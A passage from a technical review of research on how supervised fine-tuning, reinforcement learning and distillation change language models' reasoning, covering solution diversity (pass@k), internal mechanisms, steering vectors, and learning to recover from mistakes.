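where a larger λ means that the model relies more heavily on a few favourite steps. RL made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, and SFT reduced it to about a third. If a step's frequency in the base model halved every 60 ranks, for example, it would halve every 24 ranks after RL and every 180 after SFT.

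Different developers trained these models on different data, so the training method alone may not explain the contrast. R1's training sets also contained several solutions to the same problem, which could explain the variety. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the data used to train s1.1, which has only one R1 solution for each of its thousand questions. The number of correct paths still rose.

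### When SFT narrows the range

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that SFT can also make a model's solutions less varied. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased training problems from GSM8K and MATH, going through the data ten times. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Late in training, Gemma's 100 attempts at a GSM8K problem tended to reach the same answer through the same sequence of calculations.

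This decline is relative to an earlier stage of SFT, so it does not show that the final model could solve fewer problems than the base model. Dang and colleagues reversed it by averaging the final model's parameters with those saved after the first pass through the data. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final model and, with a suitable weighting of the two, a higher pass@k than the early model.

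In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace the loss of coverage to "forks in the road", where several next steps look equally good and the demonstration takes one without giving a reason. A model cannot learn the reason from such data, but the SFT loss still rewards it for becoming confident about which step to take.

They tested this with a task in which the model calculates a variable through a chain of about ten additions. Two chains start from the same variable, but only one leads to the target. Some demonstrations worked forward from the starting variable, so the first step was already on the right chain, with no explanation of how to choose it. Others worked backward from the target, which required no choice between chains. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, another small model, on 6,400 examples of one kind or the other.

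With backward demonstrations, both models soon reached nearly perfect scores and stayed there. With forward demonstrations, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@k at large k first rose and then fell. By the end, the models were about as confident when they chose the wrong chain as when they chose the right one.

Confidence can cause this, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model makes no arithmetic errors and picks at random between two chains, one of which is correct. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If it instead picks one chain 99% of the time, and that chain is correct on 60% of problems, its pass@1 rises to about 60%, but its pass@8 drops to 63% because it usually repeats the wrong chain on the other 40%.

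The order of the steps might have made the backward version easier for other reasons. The researchers therefore kept the forward order but added a sentence naming the variables on the path to the target as the reason for the choice. With this sentence, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached a pass@1 of 93% and a pass@32 of 100%, and neither fell during the rest of training. This control is strong evidence that unexplained choices can cause the loss, at least in a task this simple.

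The models still seem able to produce the lost solutions. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on rephrased school mathematics problems, and pass@k again fell late in training. They recovered much of the loss by making the models start their answers with different words, chosen from the eight most likely. At the last checkpoint, this method gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a pass@16 of 81%, but raising the temperature gave 80%, so the first word may not be especially important.

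### Several solutions to the same problem

If unexplained choices are the cause, showing the model more than one choice for each problem should help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with GSM8K solutions, half in ordinary language and half in Python. Models that saw only one kind of solution for each problem came to strongly favor one kind for a given problem, and their pass@k at large k declined. It declined much less when each problem came with both kinds, and those models kept using both. The overall proportions were the same, so the difference came from seeing alternatives for the same problem.

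Zhou and Li varied the number of alternatives in Countdown. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, on solutions generated by a program and tested it on 135 new puzzles. The table's last column gives the average share of a puzzle's possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solutions found |
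|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 solution per puzzle | 12.0 | 85.6 | 47.1 |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 22.1 | 89.3 | 55.1 |
| SFT, 4 solutions | 33.3 | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 29.3 | 90.3 | 76.6 |
| RL, 25 steps | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| RL, 450 steps | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Training on eight solutions per puzzle instead of one greatly increased the variety of solutions but raised pass@256 by less than five points. A model can therefore learn many more ways to solve the same puzzles without solving many more puzzles. Using more solutions per puzzle may also have increased the total number of demonstrations, which could account for some of the improvement. Zhou and Li do not list the untrained model, so the closest baseline is the model after 25 steps of RL, which had a lower pass@256 than all four SFT models.

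The number of solutions per problem cannot be the whole explanation, because Matsutani and colleagues saw more correct paths after training on only one solution per question. Those solutions were long chains of thought from a strong teacher model. Such a chain often includes several approaches and the reason for dropping one, so it may contain fewer unexplained choices than a short solution. It can also contain methods the student model rarely uses.

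Another experiment by Dang and colleagues supports this reading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes through OpenThoughts-114k, which consists of R1's solutions to questions in mathematics, science and code. On the 2024 AIME, pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly as training went on but did not fall. Repetition alone does not necessarily narrow the range either. In the repetition study by Kopiczko and colleagues, sixteen passes through a small set of long solutions gave a much higher pass@16 than one pass through a large set.

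The models in these studies also start with different success rates. A student model that rarely solves competition problems can gain a lot from a strong teacher, which can hide some loss of variety. Any loss is easier to see in a model that can already solve most school problems within 32 attempts, because few problems remain for it to learn to solve.

### Two ways to protect variety

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes which demonstrations the model trains on. The method records the model's loss on every demonstration before SFT. At each training step, it skips the demonstrations in the batch whose loss has fallen most since then. The model therefore trains less on answers it has already learned and more on those to which it still assigns low probability.

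After OLMo-3 7B was trained on mathematics, its pass@16 on four years of AIME problems was 18.3% with TailSFT and 15.2% with ordinary SFT. On OMEGA, another mathematics benchmark, the two methods were practically equal. After training on code, pass@16 on the programming benchmark MBPP+ was 78.8% with TailSFT and 74.7% with ordinary SFT, but pass@1 was 1.7 points lower with TailSFT. The largest gain on any coding test was 16.8 points.

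Greater variety also helped with later RL, which depends on having correct attempts to reward. RL from the TailSFT models gave a final pass@1 up to 3.9 points higher than RL from the ordinary SFT models. These results show that TailSFT keeps or adds more range than ordinary SFT, but they don't show how far either method goes beyond the base model. Sixteen attempts are also too few to find the limit of a model's range.

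In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) changed the demonstrations instead. Their method, DRY-SFT, has the model write five solutions to each problem in sequence, with each prompt including any earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then train the model to give each of the five solutions in response to the problem alone. They do not check whether the solutions are correct.

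They tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with three programming benchmarks. As a control, they trained the same model on five solutions it had written independently. The table gives scores in percent and the control's change in percentage points.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before → after | pass@100, before → after | Control's change in pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7 → 73.5 | 85.1 → 96.0 | +0.7 |
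| MBPP+ | 66.5 → 64.8 | 74.9 → 87.4 | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7 → 29.3 | 50.7 → 63.2 | −3.4 |

DRY-SFT made single attempts less reliable, but the fine-tuned model was ahead from the second or third attempt on. The control shows that training on the model's own answers is not enough by itself. Those answers come from the model's existing distribution, so learning them changes little.

Across the three benchmarks, the base model failed all 200 attempts at each of 600 problems, and the fine-tuned model solved 244 of them within 200 attempts. But the base model also solved 37 problems that the fine-tuned model never did. The number of problems solved therefore rose from 942 to 1,149 out of 1,542.

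The researchers had tested the model on the same problems it had written its training solutions for, so they repeated the experiment, training on half the problems and testing on the other half. On the unseen half of DS-1000, a set of data science tasks, pass@100 rose from 52.3% to 69.6%, so the model had not simply memorised solutions.

The method works best on models whose solutions are very similar before training. Fithian and colleagues applied it to nine open models, and the initial variety of a model's programs explained 65% of the differences in how much the models improved. Some models that already wrote varied programs got worse.

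### New ability or better sampling?

The 244 newly solved problems look like capability creation if the budget is 200 ordinary attempts. But the base model wrote all the training solutions when its prompt contained earlier attempts, without help from a stronger model, a human or a correctness check. If the budget allows such prompts, many of the new solutions may already have been within what Li and Liu call the model's accessible support.

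Part of the gain doesn't require training. Raising the base model's temperature from 0.8 to 2.6 increased its pass@100 on HumanEval+ from 85.1% to 91.0%, more than half the way to DRY-SFT's 96.0%. The remaining difference is within statistical uncertainty, although DRY-SFT's correct programs varied more in structure.

DRY-SFT is therefore better evidence of improved sampling than of new ability. Fithian and colleagues leave open whether the variety was already in the base model's parameters or arises only as the model reads its earlier attempts. A partial test would be to have the base model write long chains of different solutions to the 244 problems. If it solved most of them, fine-tuning would mainly have made those solutions available without the special prompt.

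Distillation from R1 is more likely to have created new abilities, because the student trained on R1's solutions, which could contain methods that the student would almost never try on its own. Pass@k alone cannot confirm this, since a different prompt or a higher temperature might produce solutions that the base model never produced in ordinary sampling.

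## What changes inside the network?

Counting solved problems doesn't show how a model solves them, so researchers also compare the network before and after fine-tuning to see whether a new skill relies on mechanisms from pretraining. In the cases they have examined, the fine-tuned model still uses many of the old mechanisms, which fine-tuning has strengthened or connected differently. It is much harder to show that the base model could have used those mechanisms without help.

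### How to find a mechanism

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of heads and other parts that together produce a behaviour.

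One way to look for a mechanism is probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a fact, such as a running count, from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the model may not use it. Pruning tests this more directly. Researchers switch off some parts and see which abilities disappear or come back. They can also transplant activations from one model into another and see whether the behaviour moves with them. In steering, they add a vector v to the activations h while the model writes:

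h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. If adding v makes the model check its work, v is a direction that triggers checking.

### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small networks whose training they controlled completely. In one experiment, they pretrained a model on tasks that included counting a given letter in a string. The letter was nearly always *a* and was *b* only once in a thousand times. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*. The model could get every training answer right by counting *a* and adding one.

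After fine-tuning, the model counted *a*'s badly, but it still had the skill. When Jain and colleagues pruned 5 to 15 neurons, it could count *a*'s again and got worse at its new task. A probe could also read the number of *a*'s from the activations. The researchers call the small learned addition a wrapper because it changes what the model does with an old skill and leaves the skill almost intact. The effect was clearest at a low learning rate.

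They also tested models that write simple children's stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model still put a twist in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised this to 56%. A model whose pretraining had contained no twists also started at 12%, but it reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300, so the first model had evidently kept some of its earlier ability to write twists.

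In the counting experiment, the researchers made a wrapper likely by planting a shortcut that needed only one extra addition. When *b* was more common in pretraining and the shortcut sometimes failed, the model learned to count *b* properly during fine-tuning. The wrapper result therefore shows that fine-tuning can hide a skill without removing it, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning can also build one.

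### The same circuit, more accurate

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the pretrained model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt describes seven boxes with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

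A circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B matched the full model's accuracy when all other heads were disabled. Some heads locate the correct object in the text, others pass on its position, and a final group retrieves the object. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads scored 72% to 73% on their own. Fine-tuning had improved the original circuit, but this accounts for less than half of the 16-point gain. A new search of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly the whole original circuit and worked in the same way.

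Transplanting the output of an arithmetic model's fetching heads into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to match the arithmetic model's. The two models must therefore encode objects in compatible ways. However, the fetching heads act directly on the final prediction, so their output is already close to the answer. The transplant shows where the improvement appears, but not that Llama-7B could have produced the better output itself.

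### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models can already carry out the different kinds of step needed to solve a mathematics problem. They sorted about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' chains of thought by their activations and found that 10 to 20 categories described them reasonably well. The categories included restating the problem, recalling a standard equation, doing arithmetic, proposing candidate answers and checking progress.

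For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to continue the text as the reasoning model had. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. The reasoning model's activations indicate which category of step should come next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 from the 2025 version of the paper. The gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain over the base model. All figures are percentages.

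| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
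| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 | 15.8 |

Venhoff and colleagues concluded that base models can already perform the steps and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. But the 91% figure comes from QwQ-32B, whose training included RL. The other four reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 through SFT, and two of them gave much weaker results.

Venhoff and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 with newly trained vectors and four additional models trained by RL, and the contrast became sharper. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and only about 11% for SFT-distilled ones. The distilled models' hybrids did worse despite having more of their tokens steered on MATH-500 (12% to 23%, compared with 5% to 12%).

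This fits the pass@k results, in which distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve and RL mostly did not. However, the vectors may have worked less well for distilled models. The researchers trained the vectors on solutions cut off at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write far more. With the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 went into restating the problem, which does little to solve it.

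When steering works, it can make the model actually check its answer. One problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong without steering. With steering, it first arrived at 1, judged this too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17. It did not prove that no larger value is possible.

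### What the vectors bring with them

Even a hybrid that closed the whole gap would not show that the base model can reason unaided, because the reasoning model selects which kind of step comes next. In the 2025 version, the reasoning model also helped choose the steering strength. The hybrid tried several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

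Choosing the right step can be most of the difficulty. In a ten-step solution like the earlier example, the chances of choosing correctly at each step multiply. A model that carries out every step perfectly but picks at random among four kinds of step each time, only one of which works, would finish about once in a million attempts.

But the controls in the 2025 version suggest that timing mattered less than the paper's title implies. Besides the vectors for each category, the hybrid used a general vector trained on whole stretches of the reasoning model's text. With this vector alone, Qwen2.5-32B scored 76.8% on MATH-500, a gain of 13 points, compared with 21 for the full hybrid with QwQ-32B. With all the vectors but the category chosen at random, it scored 77.8%. About two thirds of the full hybrid's gain therefore did not depend on choosing the right kind of step at the right time. Much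 of the gain probably came from a general push towards writing like a reasoning model.

All these vectors also carry information from training on the reasoning model's text. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply suitable text for hundreds of different problems. Their argument is convincing for the calculations, which the base model must carry out itself. But a little information can make a large difference to a model's score, as a few hundred bytes did in the program-length experiments described earlier, and each steering vector contains thousands of numbers.

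A better test would take the vector from the base model, as Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) did in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when they added it to the model's R1-distilled version, but not when they added it to Llama-3.1-8B itself. The base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to backtracking. One direction is limited evidence, and the researchers suspect that several work together.

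### Before and after distillation

Steering shows what researchers can get out of a base model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) investigates what SFT changed by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its R1-distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers kept the distilled model's attention heads, restored the base model's MLPs and trained a small adapter beside each MLP to supply the difference between the two models' MLPs. Each adapter consists of thousands of features that are each active on only a few tokens, so researchers can work out what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

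A language model sorted the features by this text. About 9% had to do with the habits of reasoning models, such as writing "Wait" or revisiting an assumption. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 48% to ordinary language. With the whole adapter, the fine-tuned model averaged 55.2% on four mathematics and science benchmarks and wrote 7,216 tokens per answer. Removing the reasoning features shortened its answers by 61% but lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. Removing the technical features lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and removing the language features lowered it by 2.7.

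SFT on long chains of thought therefore changed much more than the reasoning style. Yu and colleagues cite a stronger conclusion from another analysis, that SFT mainly adds knowledge about the task. The adapter results cannot confirm this, because a feature marks only a difference between the two models. Hu, Ward and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned MLP may do the same calculation as before but write the result in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction.

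One study traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. The features also relied heavily on the base model's calculations. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) similarly reports that most of the features that influence "wait" exist both before and after fine-tuning, but a substantial number, some promoting the word and others suppressing it, are found only in the fine-tuned model.

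Other studies find that the network's overall layout stays the same. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the layers most important for mathematics hardly changed after pretraining. Reasoning models also used about as much of their depth as their base models, which suggests that they improve by writing more rather than by doing deeper calculations for each token.

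Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the main case for new mechanisms in *Thinking Sparks!*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on R1's solutions and, every 100 steps, mapped the circuit it used on AIME problems. Many attention heads joined the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. When they trained the same model with RL, fewer heads joined, and many dropped out again. A "new" head here is an existing one that has become influential enough to count as part of the circuit, since fine-tuning does not add heads to a network.

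It is less clear that these heads do the reasoning. To find them, Park and colleagues compared openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with the base model's usual openings, so some heads may only control style. After fine-tuning, their model also stopped solving more problems than it started solving. Switching off about ten of its new heads reduced its scores to nearly zero on several benchmarks, but this does not show that the heads are specific to reasoning, because switching off heads involved in answering trivia questions reduced every score to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1.

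Tests on new heads in R1's students gave conflicting results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter student, switching off a handful of these heads lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%, a difference of three problems. In the 7-billion-parameter student, doing the same raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%.

The reasoning of that larger student depends on changes to its MLPs as well as its attention heads. Before adding their adapters, Hu, Ward and colleagues tested it with all its own attention heads but the base model's MLPs. Its answers were only slightly longer and more accurate than the base model's.

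## Can correct solutions teach a model to recover from its own mistakes?

During SFT, a model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstration's earlier tokens. In use, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. If no demonstration contains a mistake, the model never practises recovering from one. Long chains of thought from reasoning models do contain wrong turns and corrections, so SFT on them can in principle teach recovery. It is less certain that models trained this way learn to catch their own mistakes, so several groups now train a model on its own attempts.

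### How mistakes accumulate

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once a model departs from the reference text, its later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and use.

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution wrong 0.1% of the time and can never recover. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is

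0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Over 10,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the model instead notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.01%, and it completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time.

The calculation ignores what happens after the first mistake, when the model may make many more. The theory of imitation learning, which studies machines that learn to act by copying an expert, deals with this case. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate their bound. For a task of H steps, each worth up to one point, and a learner with error rate ε on the expert's own path, it is roughly

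expected loss ≤ ε · H²

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, a model would spend an average of about 5 steps off track in a 100-step task and 368 in a 1,000-step task. If it always recovered at the next step, those averages would be 0.1 and 1, so the loss would grow only in proportion to the length.

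DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, was designed to achieve this slower growth. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Its loss grows with μH, where μ is the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Growth is linear when mistakes are easy to repair, because μ is then small, but if a mistake can't be repaired, μ can be as large as H and growth becomes quadratic again.

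Imitation from fixed demonstrations can also do much better than the worst case. The loss that SFT uses adds up over the whole demonstration. A model that gives every correct step a probability of 0.999 has a total loss of about 0.1 on a 100-step demonstration and about 1 on a 1,000-step one, so the same error rate is easier to detect in longer demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that with this loss, if only the final result counts, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with their length.

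This guarantee holds only if the model uses the same parameters at every step and can match the expert exactly. A small student probably cannot match a much larger teacher, so the guarantee does not directly apply to distillation. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer tasks did not hurt imitation of a simulated walking robot or an Atari player. Their results on language generation were similar but less clear.

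Distilled students drift from their teachers. Yan and colleagues had their four-billion-parameter student answer 50,000 questions from its own training set, limiting each answer to 1.5 times the length of the teacher's. The student hit the limit on 15,000 questions. In an earlier test, this happened more often when the teacher's answer was long. An answer that hits the limit could still reach the right result if allowed to continue, so these figures measure departure from the teacher more directly than mistakes.

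### What a model learns from shortest solutions

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that a model can learn to solve a task from perfect demonstrations and still be extremely slow to leave a dead end. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as a correct final answer.)

The task is to find a path through a graph. From the start, a single edge leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", which are pairs of points with L parallel edges between them, and ends in a leaf. One of these leaves is the target. The model chooses each edge using only the edge it has just taken, so it has no information at the fork about which branch leads to the target. Before fine-tuning, it chooses among the available edges at random.

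The demonstrations for SFT are shortest paths from the start to a leaf, and they only go forwards. SFT therefore teaches the model to keep going forwards with near certainty. It does not change what the model does when facing backwards, because no demonstration contains that situation.

To return from a wrong leaf to the fork, the model has to cross each diamond backwards. When L = 5, five of the six edges at the far side of a diamond lead back through it, so the model continues in the right direction with probability 5/6. At the near side, only one of the six edges leads on towards the fork. The chance of getting past one diamond is therefore 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If the model turns around at any point, it goes all the way to the leaf again, as it was trained to do. On average, it needs about 370 tries to get back to the fork with three diamonds and about 7 trillion with 15.

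RL rewards the model for reaching the target and penalizes every step. The model's own attempts include wrong branches, and turning back into one makes the attempt longer. Wei and Kim prove that the model eventually learns to keep going in whichever direction it faces, so it leaves a dead branch without detours. Early in training, it may instead learn to turn around in the middle of a branch, because it often faces backwards by chance rather than because it has reached a leaf.

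The expected search times then grow as follows:

- after SFT on shortest paths: W · Lᴷ
- after RL: W · K

In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 diamonds and L = 5, the RL-trained model needed about 900 steps.

The proof depends heavily on how simple the model is. The model has a separate parameter for every pair of current and next edge, so learning to go forwards cannot affect what it does when it faces backwards. A neural network shares parameters across situations, so training on correct solutions could strengthen or weaken its ability to backtrack. Most of the difference also disappears if a simple external program prevents the model from taking the same edge in the same direction twice. The search time after SFT then grows only with W · K · L.

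The other important assumption is that the demonstrations contain no failed attempts. This is true of most textbook solutions but not of long chains of thought. When Wei and Kim instead train the original model by SFT on the RL-trained model's paths, which include wrong branches and returns from them, its search time also grows only with W · K. In this setting, the limit comes from the demonstrations, not the SFT loss. The theorem may also help explain why short NuminaMath solutions taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct so much less than long chains of thought did, although the two kinds of solution differ in many other ways.

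### Turning failed attempts into demonstrations

If the demonstrations are the problem, developers can deliberately add failures to them. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model on correct solutions. The model then tries to continue from various points along those solutions, and a program checks each step. Every failed branch becomes a new demonstration whose correct response is a command to return to the step where the branch began, together with the reason. The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples and on successful continuations, then repeat the process with the updated model.

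In the clearest test, the model had to reach a goal in a hidden graph while avoiding a failure point, and it saw only the moves available from its current position. It was also tested on 4×4 Sudoku, where it filled in one cell at a time, and on Blocksworld, where it planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Model | SFT on correct solutions only | SFT with failed branches |
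|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 82 |
| Sudoku, hardest level | Qwen3-4B | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 50.4 |

On the hidden graph, the model trained only on correct paths backtracked about once every two problems, while the other model backtracked about twice per problem. The other model also returned to the exact point where the path had gone wrong in 48% of its backtracks, compared with 23% for the model trained only on correct paths.

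The Blocksworld result is weaker evidence for recovery. The reported gain is 13 points in the abstract and 21 in the detailed results, but backtracking accounts for only part of either figure. Nearly 700 problems could be solved only by the model trained on failed branches, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of them. Most of the others probably became solvable because exploration had also produced many more training examples.

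Training seems to work better when the mistakes are the model's own current ones. A fresh copy of Qwen3-4B trained once on all the collected examples solved 69% to 74% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with about 82% for the model that had gone through the rounds, though the extra training in those rounds could explain some of the difference. Training with three passes through the failed branches instead of one improved the model's choice of return points but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved.

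All of these tasks have an exact checker, and on the hidden graph a dead end is obvious once the model reaches it. The model has to learn where to return to, but it does not have to notice a subtle mistake in its own reasoning, which is often the hard part of recovering from a mistake in a long mathematical solution.

### When a student backtracks less

Training on long chains of thought does not guarantee that a model will correct itself more often. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems in quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics. The model had been distilled from R1 and already wrote long chains of thought. For SFT, they used only correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. For comparison, they trained the same base model with RL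 on the same problems. Each model then made 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems of the same type.

| | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 7,148 | 8,361 | 7,136 |
| Backtracks per attempt | 24.2 | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| Backtracks per correct attempt | 12.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Backtracks per wrong attempt | 31.4 | 19.9 | 27.7 |

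SFT reduced backtracking by 40% while making the solutions longer. Accuracy rose by 19 points, so the drop in backtracking was not necessarily a loss. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct, and the base model may often have backtracked from correct steps.

In its wrong attempts, the SFT model wrote about 12,500 tokens on average, compared with 9,400 for the base model, but corrected itself less than half as often per token. Woodward and colleagues suggest that it had copied the length of the demonstrations without reasoning more deeply. RL hardly changed the total number of backtracks, but a larger share of them occurred in successful attempts, as one would expect if RL rewarded corrections that worked.

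However, the researchers counted backtracks by searching for phrases such as "I made a mistake" and "Let me recalculate". A student of Qwen3 may use different words when it corrects itself, or correct itself without saying so, which would make the count too low. Comparing the student's counts with the teacher's would help show whether the student had lost a habit or simply adopted the teacher's. Still, the results show that a student trained on correct long solutions can learn to solve more problems without visibly correcting itself more often.

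### Letting the teacher continue the student's work

Yan and colleagues wanted to give their student practice with its own text while keeping ordinary SFT. They took the 15,000 student answers that had run into the length limit, cut each one at a random point in its second half and had the teacher write the rest. They then trained the student on the complete text of the 12,700 examples that remained after filtering, including the part it had written itself.

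This last stage of training raised the student's scores on five benchmarks by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. In a smaller experiment with 7,700 such examples, the 2024 AIME score did not change and the 2025 score rose by 0.6 points. These gains are too small to show that the student learned to recover.

A variation on the smaller experiment also casts doubt on that explanation. When the researchers trained only on the teacher's part of each answer, the 2024 AIME score fell by 2.5 points and the 2025 score by 1.9. Any correction of the student's mistakes would be in the teacher's part, so one would expect that part to carry most of the benefit. Yan and colleagues conclude that the student's own text is valuable training data. Training on only the second half of an answer may also have disrupted how the student normally builds a solution.

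### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation relies entirely on the student's own text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an AI company, the reward for a token is

r = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

where each p is the probability that the model in question gives to the token after the student's text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely in that context. If the two models agree, the reward is zero.

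One example in the post is a trick question about how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, treated it as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began this reasoning, but not the wrong final answer that followed from it. The method can therefore locate the source of a mistake, which a single reward for the whole answer cannot do. But it teaches recovery only if the teacher would itself correct the mistaken reasoning at that point and the student sometimes tries to, because only tokens that the student writes receive a reward.

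On-policy distillation uses the update rule of RL, with the teacher's scores as rewards. It is not SFT, because there is no example answer to imitate and training can lower a token's probability as well as raise it. Beresnev et al. and Yan et al. do use SFT, even though the student helped write the training text. If a teacher supplied the next token at each point the student reached, as the expert does in DAgger, training on those tokens would also be SFT.

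Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. SFT on 400,000 demonstrations first brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. Then 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that SFT alone would need about two million demonstrations to reach the same score. That would take 9 times as much computation as the on-policy stage if the demonstrations already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them first.

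Nobody ran the larger SFT experiment, so the compute savings are based on an extrapolation. OpenThinker3-7B, which has a different base model, came close to 70% with 1.2 million demonstrations, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude but may be too high. The post also quotes the Qwen team's direct comparison of RL and on-policy distillation, both starting from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on the same exam. RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

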